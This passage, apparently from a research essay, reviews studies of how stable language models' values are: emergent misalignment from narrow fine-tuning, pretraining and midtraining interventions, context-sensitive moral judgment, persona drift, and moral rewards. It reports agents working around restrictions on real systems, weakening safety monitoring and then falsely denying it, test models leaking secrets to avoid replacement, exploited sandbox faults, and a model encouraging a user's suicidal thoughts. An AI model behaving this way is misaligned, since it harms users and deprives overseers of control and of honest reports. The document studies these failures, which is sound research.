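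*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This explanation treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against its assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs, and a decent one would leave a flaw in one program in a hundred. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after four of them:

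1/1,000,000 × 50⁴ = 6.25

The odds of malice are now about six to one. If a teacher had asked for the flawed programs, a decent assistant would have written them too, so writing them would not be evidence of malice. This fits the result with educational code.

Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 downloadable models, which had to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the other 12 models, only two, both very large, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did in one run.

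In the affected models, misalignment appeared late in training. At the last saved step before it became detectable, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. Misalignment counted as detectable once there was a statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so small changes may have begun sooner. The delay is some evidence against the idea that a model quickly infers it is a villain. Perhaps it learns the coding task first, and its character changes only when further training can do little to improve its performance on that task.

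Misalignment rates can be low after training on code but higher after training on other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data, 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance, based on 1,344 answers per model. The damage also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards.

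### Can more training reverse it?

Wang and colleagues found that further training could quickly reverse the misalignment. They started with a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of good health advice brought the figure down to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so good advice on another subject seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the original behaviour in place.

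The reversal was less complete in later experiments. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. They scored how harmful the models' answers were, using the worst of ten answers to each question, and separately asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table averages the three sizes.

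| | Original | After bad data | After good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Code: harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The largest trivia model recovered well, from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model didn't recover at all. In both kinds of training, the models' stated intentions came much closer to normal than their answers did. A developer who only asked a retrained model about its intentions would overestimate how much it had recovered.

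Some quick recoveries may also have had little to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and another round of bad advice didn't bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. It isn't clear how far this affects OpenAI's result, though secure and insecure programs probably differ less in length.

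Researchers can also improve a misaligned model without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. The researchers took a direction for honesty from the activations of the original model and pushed the misaligned model's activations along it. The rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and the model did better on a test of honesty than the original had. The misaligned model evidently still represented honesty in much the same way, even though training had changed how it behaved.

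### Fragile values, or one character?

These experiments could mean that a model's good values are superficial and that training on a few thousand examples can remove them. They could also mean that a model has something like a character, whose parts change together. If its values were separate, training it to write bad code would make its code worse without changing its attitude to murder.

Models' self-descriptions partly support the second reading. After training on wrong trivia, the GPT-4.1 models called themselves more harmful and their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire shifted, although their training included no examples of either. But Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that models' self-descriptions don't always match their behavior. They trained a Qwen model separately on six kinds of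 bad data, then showed each version descriptions of a good AI system and a bad one and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the bad one at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the good one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of test questions.

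These last three resemble a man who sincerely calls himself honest but lies to his wife about money. In the models' activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were almost at right angles, so training could change one without much changing the other. Most of the misaligned models also still answered many questions decently, so emergent misalignment isn't simply a switch from one complete character to another.

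Even so, bad conduct on one subject often spreads to others, and so does good conduct, as the health advice showed. Linked values are easier to teach, because a developer doesn't need an example for every situation, but they are also easier to lose. People's values are linked too, as the surveys of German pupils showed, but people can often confine their misconduct to one part of their lives. A man who cheats on his taxes for years may remain a devoted father, and nobody would expect him to start encouraging serious crimes.

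### The pull of pretraining

Values can also persist because training doesn't fully overwrite what came before. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour during further training. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so better predictions mean smaller files.

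Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller set used to align the model, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, adjusted so that they are comparable. As the new data grows, both get worse, and their rates of change are related by:

dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The relation holds only up to a constant factor. Suppose a developer used 10 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 million for alignment, so that k, the ratio of the two, is 1,000. If some new data worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.0001, it should worsen the fit to the alignment data by about 0.1. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, one 1,000 times stiffer than the other. A pull that stretches the soft spring by 10 centimetres stretches the stiff one by a tenth of a millimetre.

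The theorem assumes that the model learns all three sets together. Real training takes them in order, which gives the latest data extra influence, so the figure of 1,000 doesn't predict what would happen in an actual model. The authors also tested the idea by training small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Positive sentiment fell fastest in the models trained on the largest number of positive reviews, and then the decline slowed. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

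That fits a spring returning to rest, except that the models with the most positive training ended up more negative than the others. If all of them had only been returning to the same pretrained behaviour, they should have ended up behaving alike.

Elasticity looks like the way people's answers return to a settled disposition after a disturbance, except that the baseline in people is their own adult outlook and in a model it is pretraining. Pretraining includes the swindler's letters as well as the honest woman's, so a strong pull towards it could weaken the values that post-training added. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most when they learned to write insecure code. But losing safety training can't be the whole explanation of emergent misalignment, because OpenAI produced the same effect in a version of GPT-4o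 that had never had any.

### Good examples in pretraining

If models are drawn back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, developers could try to improve that behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying what the text said about AI. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI. For others, they added invented articles, lectures and stories in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. These made up about 1% of the total text.

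They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows the percentage of bad choices before post-training. The second column covers questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Matching documents written | No matching documents |
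|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no preference. The stories of good AI created a strong preference for good actions, which extended to new scenarios, but the stories of bad AI didn't create a clear preference for bad ones. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on stories of good AI 9%. The difference also persisted when the researchers trained the models further on harmless material.

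But the good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The researchers also had the resources for only one run of each kind, and choosing between two written actions is very different from carrying one out.

A smaller experiment found that values taught through documents can fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model on roughly 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals, and trained another copy on questions and compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals and the second 40%. After 2,500 unrelated training examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The model trained on documents had lost its advantage, though it probably still scored higher than a model given neither kind of training would have. In a related experiment,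 training on documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this effect survived some further training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training explains why their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues. They added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before post-training. The amount of training also differed, with about five million tokens of documents in one study and over five billion in the other. A test that varied the order and the amount separately could show which matters.

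Models have also sometimes acted to protect their existing values from further training, which is desirable only if those values are good.

### Is pretraining a kind of innate endowment?

Pretraining resembles the first draft that nativists think children inherit, in that it comes before the post-training that turns a model into an assistant and makes some of the lessons of post-training easy to learn. Young rhesus monkeys can learn to fear snakes from one video because they are already prepared to. Similarly, a model can become broadly malicious after training on bad car advice, apparently because pretraining has prepared it to play villains.

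This endowment isn't innate on Samuels's definition, because the model learns it. It is also much easier to redesign than a genome, and it resembles schooling more than inheritance because it works nearly as well when it arrives late. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the final 1% of training before post-training, the finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were there throughout.

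The resemblance is weakest during later learning. A girl's genes stay the same whatever she learns at school, and any inherited drives continue to reward some experiences and punish others. An inherited aversion to other people's pain, for example, would go on making cruelty unpleasant. In a model, fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, and the pretraining loss is no longer applied to correct any drift. Elasticity is a trace of past training, and enough new training can overcome it.

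Pretraining also supplies examples of both kindness and cruelty without favouring either. The good examples in Tice's experiment worked by linking one kind of character to the role of AI assistant. Adding them worked much better than removing most of what people write about AI, perhaps because many of them described an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it. This resembles what Sterelny thinks adults do for children by telling them stories with villains. If pretraining has a human counterpart, it is the culture a child grows up in, though a developer can change the training data far more freely than a parent can change a culture.

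### What would be the same for a person?

Comparing a model after fine-tuning with a person after an ordinary year would be unfair. Nobody retrains people by adjusting their synapses directly, the way fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, so a fair comparison needs a human event that would put a person's values under similar strain.

A bad job is the most familiar candidate for a human equivalent of this training. An accountant in a dishonest office sees false figures every day, but she also goes home, talks to her sister and reads the news. In most of the experiments that produced emergent misalignment, the model was trained further on bad examples alone. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the programs were insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. The result for programs suggests that a model can tolerate many bad examples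 if it also sees good ones, though the threshold for health advice is low enough to worry about.

Indoctrinating a prisoner in isolation is closer to fine-tuning, because the captors can shut out competing influences. But a prisoner can repeat what the captors want to hear while privately rejecting it, and fine-tuning leaves less room for that. Training a model to give a bad answer changes whatever made that answer unlikely, so if a scruple made it unlikely, the scruple becomes weaker.

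The nearest human equivalent of this fine-tuning would be a device that monitored an accountant's brain while she decided whether to falsify a figure, then strengthened every connection that favoured doing it and weakened the rest. It would repeat this 6,000 times in one session. Brain injuries and Parkinson's medicines show that physical changes can alter people's conduct without persuading them of anything. But those changes are crude, and nobody has aimed one at a particular choice. We therefore don't know whether human values would survive such a device better than GPT-4o's survived fine-tuning on insecure code.

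A fairer experiment would put people and models under similar pressures. Researchers could follow people whose jobs require one narrow kind of dishonesty, such as salespeople who have to hide a product's faults, and see whether they become less honest or less kind elsewhere. They could then train a model on similar sales conversations, mixed with as much ordinary material as those people encounter outside work. If the model's values deteriorated broadly and the salespeople's didn't, that would be good evidence that the model's values were less stable under further learning, and not just easier for training to access.

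## Do a language model's values hold across contexts and extend to new cases?

Most people who use a language model never retrain it, but the text they give it varies widely. One user may describe a quarrel in the first person and another in the third. Someone may talk for hours about a divorce, or give the model a task unlike anything in its training. The model's judgements can therefore be sound in one conversation and poor in the next, even though its weights are the same.

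Some of this variation is noise. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues asked six chatbots to rate the same 90 descriptions of wrongdoing five times within five hours, in a different order each time. The correlation between rounds ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Ratings of disloyalty and disobedience were generally the least consistent. The chatbots rated most disloyal acts as only mildly wrong, so small changes in the ratings may have been enough to change how the acts ranked.

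### When the facts change

A judge should change her verdict when she learns a relevant fact. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond when the details of a moral dilemma change. In one of their 302 dilemmas, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers wrote three variations: one added that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another described the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaced the hostages with "your family".

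They wanted to be sure that wording and the order of the options weren't causing the changes. So they asked each question in three forms, with the two options in both orders, ten times each, and averaged the 60 answers. They then calculated:

shift = p(break the rule | changed dilemma) − p(break the rule | original dilemma)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original version, and in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages are its user's family. The shift is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

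Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The table gives average shifts in percentage points.

| Change to the dilemma | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Someone close in danger | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

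The comparison is rough, because the figures for models come from 108 dilemmas and most of the people were young Europeans. They were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have made screams and family influence their answers more. But the comparison gives no sign that models are more easily swayed than people.

Whether a shift is a fault depends on what caused it. Preventing further crimes is a real extra reason to kill the leader, although the researchers meant to keep the outcomes the same. The screams add very little, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified. The family version is harder to assess, because many people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers. Someone who believes in strict impartiality would call this a bias, and by that standard the models did better than the people.

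Models that usually kept the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much in response to the changes as models that often broke it. Models that agreed with people about the originals didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did. Conversely, OpenHermes, a small model, matched the human majority on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but the added benefits and vivid suffering tended to move it most in the dilemmas where they moved people most. A developer who checks a model only on plain versions of moral questions would miss how it responds to such changes.

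### When only the presentation changes

A different verdict is harder to justify when the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models assign blame to the narrator, the other person, both or neither. They then had another model rewrite the posts, and also varied how they asked for the verdict.

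| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Even when nothing changed, the models gave more than one verdict on 8.3% of posts across three attempts, so the trivial edits had no clear effect. Changing the point of view did have a clear effect. Some of it can be defended, because a person telling their own side may be leaving something out, whereas a third-person account sounds more neutral. But moving the instructions changed 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 39% of GPT-4.1's, even though it added no information about the quarrel. Those figures come from only 100 posts, but they are the clearest evidence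 of fragility in the study.

The 55% figure is less bad than it looks, because without instructions the models gave free-form advice, which another model then translated into a verdict. Two people who did the same translation agreed only 66% of the time. People also respond differently when a friend asks who was to blame than when the friend just describes a bad evening. Still, the models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when the researchers asked for a verdict and in only 9.2% when they didn't. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel is therefore much less likely to hear that it was their fault than someone who asks for a verdict.

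In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Human readers might also have judged him more harshly for sounding confident.

This post was a borderline case, and most of the instability was in cases like it. Rewriting a post changed the verdict only 8.9% of the time when the model had originally blamed the other person, but about half the time when it had blamed both people or neither. So a model may have fairly steady views about clear wrongs, while its verdicts on close calls depend on how someone tells the story.

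Sauter and Schirmer cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showing that people also judge choices differently when they are described in terms of gains instead of losses. If we concluded that models have no real values because their verdicts change with the wording, we would have to conclude the same about people. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give their rewritten posts to people, so nobody knows whether the models were more or less steady than human readers would have been. A fair test would need different people for each version, because someone who has already judged a post will remember their answer.

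The same weakness can have different practical consequences in people and in models, though. People's quirks vary, so they partly cancel out across a jury or a circle of friends. But one model may advise millions of users, and its quirks affect all of them in the same direction.

### Long conversations

A model's character can also drift during a conversation, which a test made of single questions would miss. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the activations of three open models. They asked each model to answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted its average activations in those roles from the average for its ordinary answers. The result is a direction, v, that works like the directions for moral foundations: the further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as its usual assistant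 self. They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character while helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles, as if to a therapist, or pressed them about their own nature. In one of these conversations, a Llama model encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

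Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but their results point more towards a settled disposition that different messages disturb. The name suggests that each reply starts from where the last one left off, as in the active updating model of survey answers. However, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, and the researchers concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. If they are right, the model should soon return to its usual behaviour when a user turns from grief back to a spreadsheet. But the user's messages depended partly on the model's earlier replies, so the exchange could still move the model away from that behaviour step by step.

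A model can move away from its assistant character without losing good values. Lu and colleagues had a model answer one question in a role, then asked it for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. Harmful answers were very rare after replies close to the assistant character and more common after replies far from it, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel moved a model about as far from the assistant character as playing a demon did, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

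The researchers could also stop a model from moving too far:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, h·v is its position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has a length of 1 and τ is 5. A reply at 7 stays at 7, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. A reply at 3 gives −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises it to 5. In two of the models, this adjustment cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making the models worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

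People also change their manner with their company, and we expect a friend to speak gently about a bereavement, so a change of manner in an emotional conversation can be appropriate. The Llama conversation was a failure because the model also stopped showing concern for the user's safety. This kind of evidence is limited to models that are now fairly old and to users that other models simulated.

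### Holding on to an assigned character

Models increasingly talk to each other as well as to people. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) simulated about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character had a place on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Three models played the characters in about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, a summary, including any change in the character's views, was added to its memory.

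Only 2% to 7% of the characters drifted substantially, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. The low rate of drift is therefore weak evidence that the models can hold on to a set of values.

The experiment also tested the models' acting rather than their own values. If a model plays a devout farmer badly, it may not know how such a person would talk, or its own training may be affecting what it says, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. To test a model's own values, researchers would have to leave out the characters, let several copies of the ordinary assistant argue over a long period, and see how they behaved afterwards.

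### Deep values and surface preferences

New cases are a problem for any learner, because examples rarely determine what someone should learn from them. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them are also family doctors. An assistant booking her next appointment could infer that she values explanations or that she likes family doctors. It could tell which is right only by learning whether she would choose a specialist who explains things well or a family doctor who doesn't.

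*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates coincidences like this on purpose. In one item, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. In all the examples, he prefers a tool that tries to avoid harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past mistakes and keeps its methods fixed. The test question swaps the styles, so that one tool avoids harm but keeps its methods fixed, while the other corrects mistakes but adapts. A model has generalised the value if it predicts that he will choose the tool that avoids harm, and the style if it predicts that he will choose the adaptable one.

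Nine models, all now superseded, averaged 0.30, and each scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The larger versions did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

It isn't obvious that this was a mistake, since someone who keeps choosing adaptable tools may well like adaptable tools. Every example fits both explanations equally well, so by Bayes' theorem, adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change the odds between them. Consistent with this, the models scored about the same with 5, 20 and 40 examples. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation the models favour before they see any examples.

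But the models still did badly when Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told them to go by the deeper value, which raised the average only to 0.33. When the researchers instead told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched values to options accurately, so they seem to have trouble spotting the value behind a series of choices. There is no comparable human score. People predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but their task was easier because they already knew which value the user preferred. The benchmark also tests whether a model can work out a user's values, which is a different skill from extending its own.

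The same ambiguity arises when developers teach a model values of its own. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a love of American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences. The documents determined which value each copy learned from the conversations. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

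Li and colleagues then applied this method, which they call midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, to a more serious problem. Their documents explained why an AI system shouldn't take harmful steps to avoid being replaced. In the test, the model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets. With the documents and some ordinary example conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another, although none of the conversations resembled the test. Reasons also seemed to help the models apply rules honestly. With rules alone, one model misused its own safety policies to justify harm 20% of the time. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations of the rules reduced it to 2%.

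### How little it takes to teach the wrong lesson

Midtraining looks much less secure when some of the later training examples contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose ships for trading voyages in a fictional world. They first trained it on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice of ship. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

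The examples in the Deep Value Benchmark make this apparent fragility less surprising. All 164 examples that could distinguish the two motives favoured profit. The other 98% fitted both motives, so they were no evidence for either. A new employee who reads a handbook about fairness, but sees her manager choose profit every time the two conflict, will also conclude that profit matters more at the company. But she might privately object and keep acting on her own sense of fairness outside work.

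Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. Even with perfect examples of five other rules, it followed the two unpractised ones only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read the charter. The benefit of reading shrank when the researchers removed stories of dispatchers following those two rules and left only descriptions of the rules.

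OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results. Training a model on the documents about badly behaved AI from Tice and colleagues' experiment made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests of conversations and tasks, models behaved much the same whether the documents had described good or bad AI. Li and colleagues may have gotten better results because they followed the documents with examples of the same values in practice.

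Even a lesson that works can have side effects on other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained models on one value at a time and measured what happened to the others in dilemmas where values conflict. If a is how well a model's actions fit a value before training, and a′ is how well they fit afterwards, the effect is:

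G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose lessons in kindness raise a model's score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8. This closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so G is 0.5. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

The similarity of two values' descriptions hardly predicted how much training a model on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's activations when it acted on the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Perhaps such training teaches a model to agree with people rather than to care about them. A developer therefore can't rely on the wording of a constitution to predict how training on one value will affect the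 others.

### What agents do when something is in the way

Baines and colleagues also found that, in conversation, the model shown 164 examples of choosing profit endorsed the charter about as readily as the model that followed it. In a related experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning about which ship to send and then chose the profitable one anyway.

In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents did things they weren't supposed to do on real computer systems. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic revealed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. This case is weak evidence of bad values, because Anthropic had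 set the models a hacking exercise and the internet connection was a human mistake. It would be stronger evidence if the models recognised that the systems were real and continued.

Afterwards, Anthropic checked its recent internal tests for models that had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model had broken through the sandbox's boundary to reach something forbidden. But the company found that models had used faults in how staff set up some sandboxes, without compromising any outside system.

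On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* described one case from July in which a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

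Later in October, ABC News reported two cases from OpenAI in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that a model trained to be a careful and honest assistant may not be careful or honest when it works alone on a task. They don't show how often models misbehave, because companies disclose the cases where something went wrong and not the many tasks that went normally. They also don't show that the models care only about finishing. Office workers share passwords and prop open fire doors to get a job done, and many would sincerely say that security matters. The false police tip and the false denial are harder to compare with ordinary corner-cutting,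 since most people would recognise both as lies.

The main gap in the disclosures is why the agents did it. An agent might not notice that a restriction applies, just as a man who never lies may not think of honesty when he sells a damp house. It might notice but believe that its instructions gave it permission. Or it might understand that it should stop but carry on because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, as many of Milgram's volunteers carried on despite their distress. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, such as broader examples, clearer instructions or a change in what training rewards.

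Controlled tests can help separate them. Anthropic has published case studies of tests in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, so that developers can measure similar failures. Researchers could rerun an agent many times from the moment before it worked around a restriction, sometimes reminding it of the rule, sometimes telling it plainly that it has no permission, and sometimes removing the reward for finishing. If a reminder stops the agent, it probably hadn't noticed that the rule applied. If it explains the rule correctly and still works around it, better knowledge of the rules won't help.

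## Would built-in moral drives make AI values more stable?

An agent that knows a rule but works around it needs a motive to follow it. People may get such motives partly from inherited drives, and developers could try to give AI systems a substitute. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gives one reason to try, reporting that language models playing repeated games often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even when the instructions made the moral issue plain.

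### Rewards for moral conduct

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote moral rewards directly into the training of a small Google model with two billion weights. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

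The model read the payoffs and the last round's moves, then chose between "action1" and "action2". The researchers avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect" so that it couldn't just repeat what it had read about a famous game. In the main experiments, its opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring choices more likely.

They compared four ways of scoring. Suppose the opponent cooperated in the last round and cooperates again in this one.

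| Reward | Rule for scoring | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | 3 | 4 |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against someone who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own points, less any penalty | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Only the selfish reward favours defecting here. The table also shows which value each reward encodes. This is much harder to tell when training is based on people's preferences. In slides for a talk on the work, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) place such rewards between hand-written rules, which generalise poorly and can contradict each other, and values inferred from behaviour, which leave more room for a model to game its reward.

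The model with the selfish reward learned to defect, and the one with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. The model with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. The one with the mixed reward defected about half the time but still learned to avoid breaking the rule against defecting against a cooperator. The researchers also trained some models with the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral one for the second half. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only with moral rewards.

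In this experiment, 500 steps of moral training largely replaced a selfish strategy. That is good news for anyone who wants to correct a selfish model, but it is little evidence that a moral model's values would be stable. The researchers didn't test the reverse order, and a similar amount of selfish training might replace a moral strategy. Unlike an inherited drive, the reward stopped when training stopped, leaving only its effect on the weights.

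To find out what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues tested them on four other games with new names for the two actions. The deontological models followed their rule almost perfectly. They mostly defected against players who had just defected, which the rule allows. The utilitarian models did worse. In one game, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 4 each, so defecting can produce a total of 8 while cooperating produces at most 2, but the utilitarian models still cooperated. They had apparently learned to cooperate, which had produced the highest total in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to aim for the highest total.

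Other tests suggest that some of the learning was shallower still. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish models looked moral and the others looked worse, because they all kept choosing the words that had been rewarded in training. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the table with a plain description of a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone, the models chose more nearly at random, though they still tended towards the choice their training had favoured. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had generalised a moral framework. The results with swapped words and reversed tables make that objection hard to answer.

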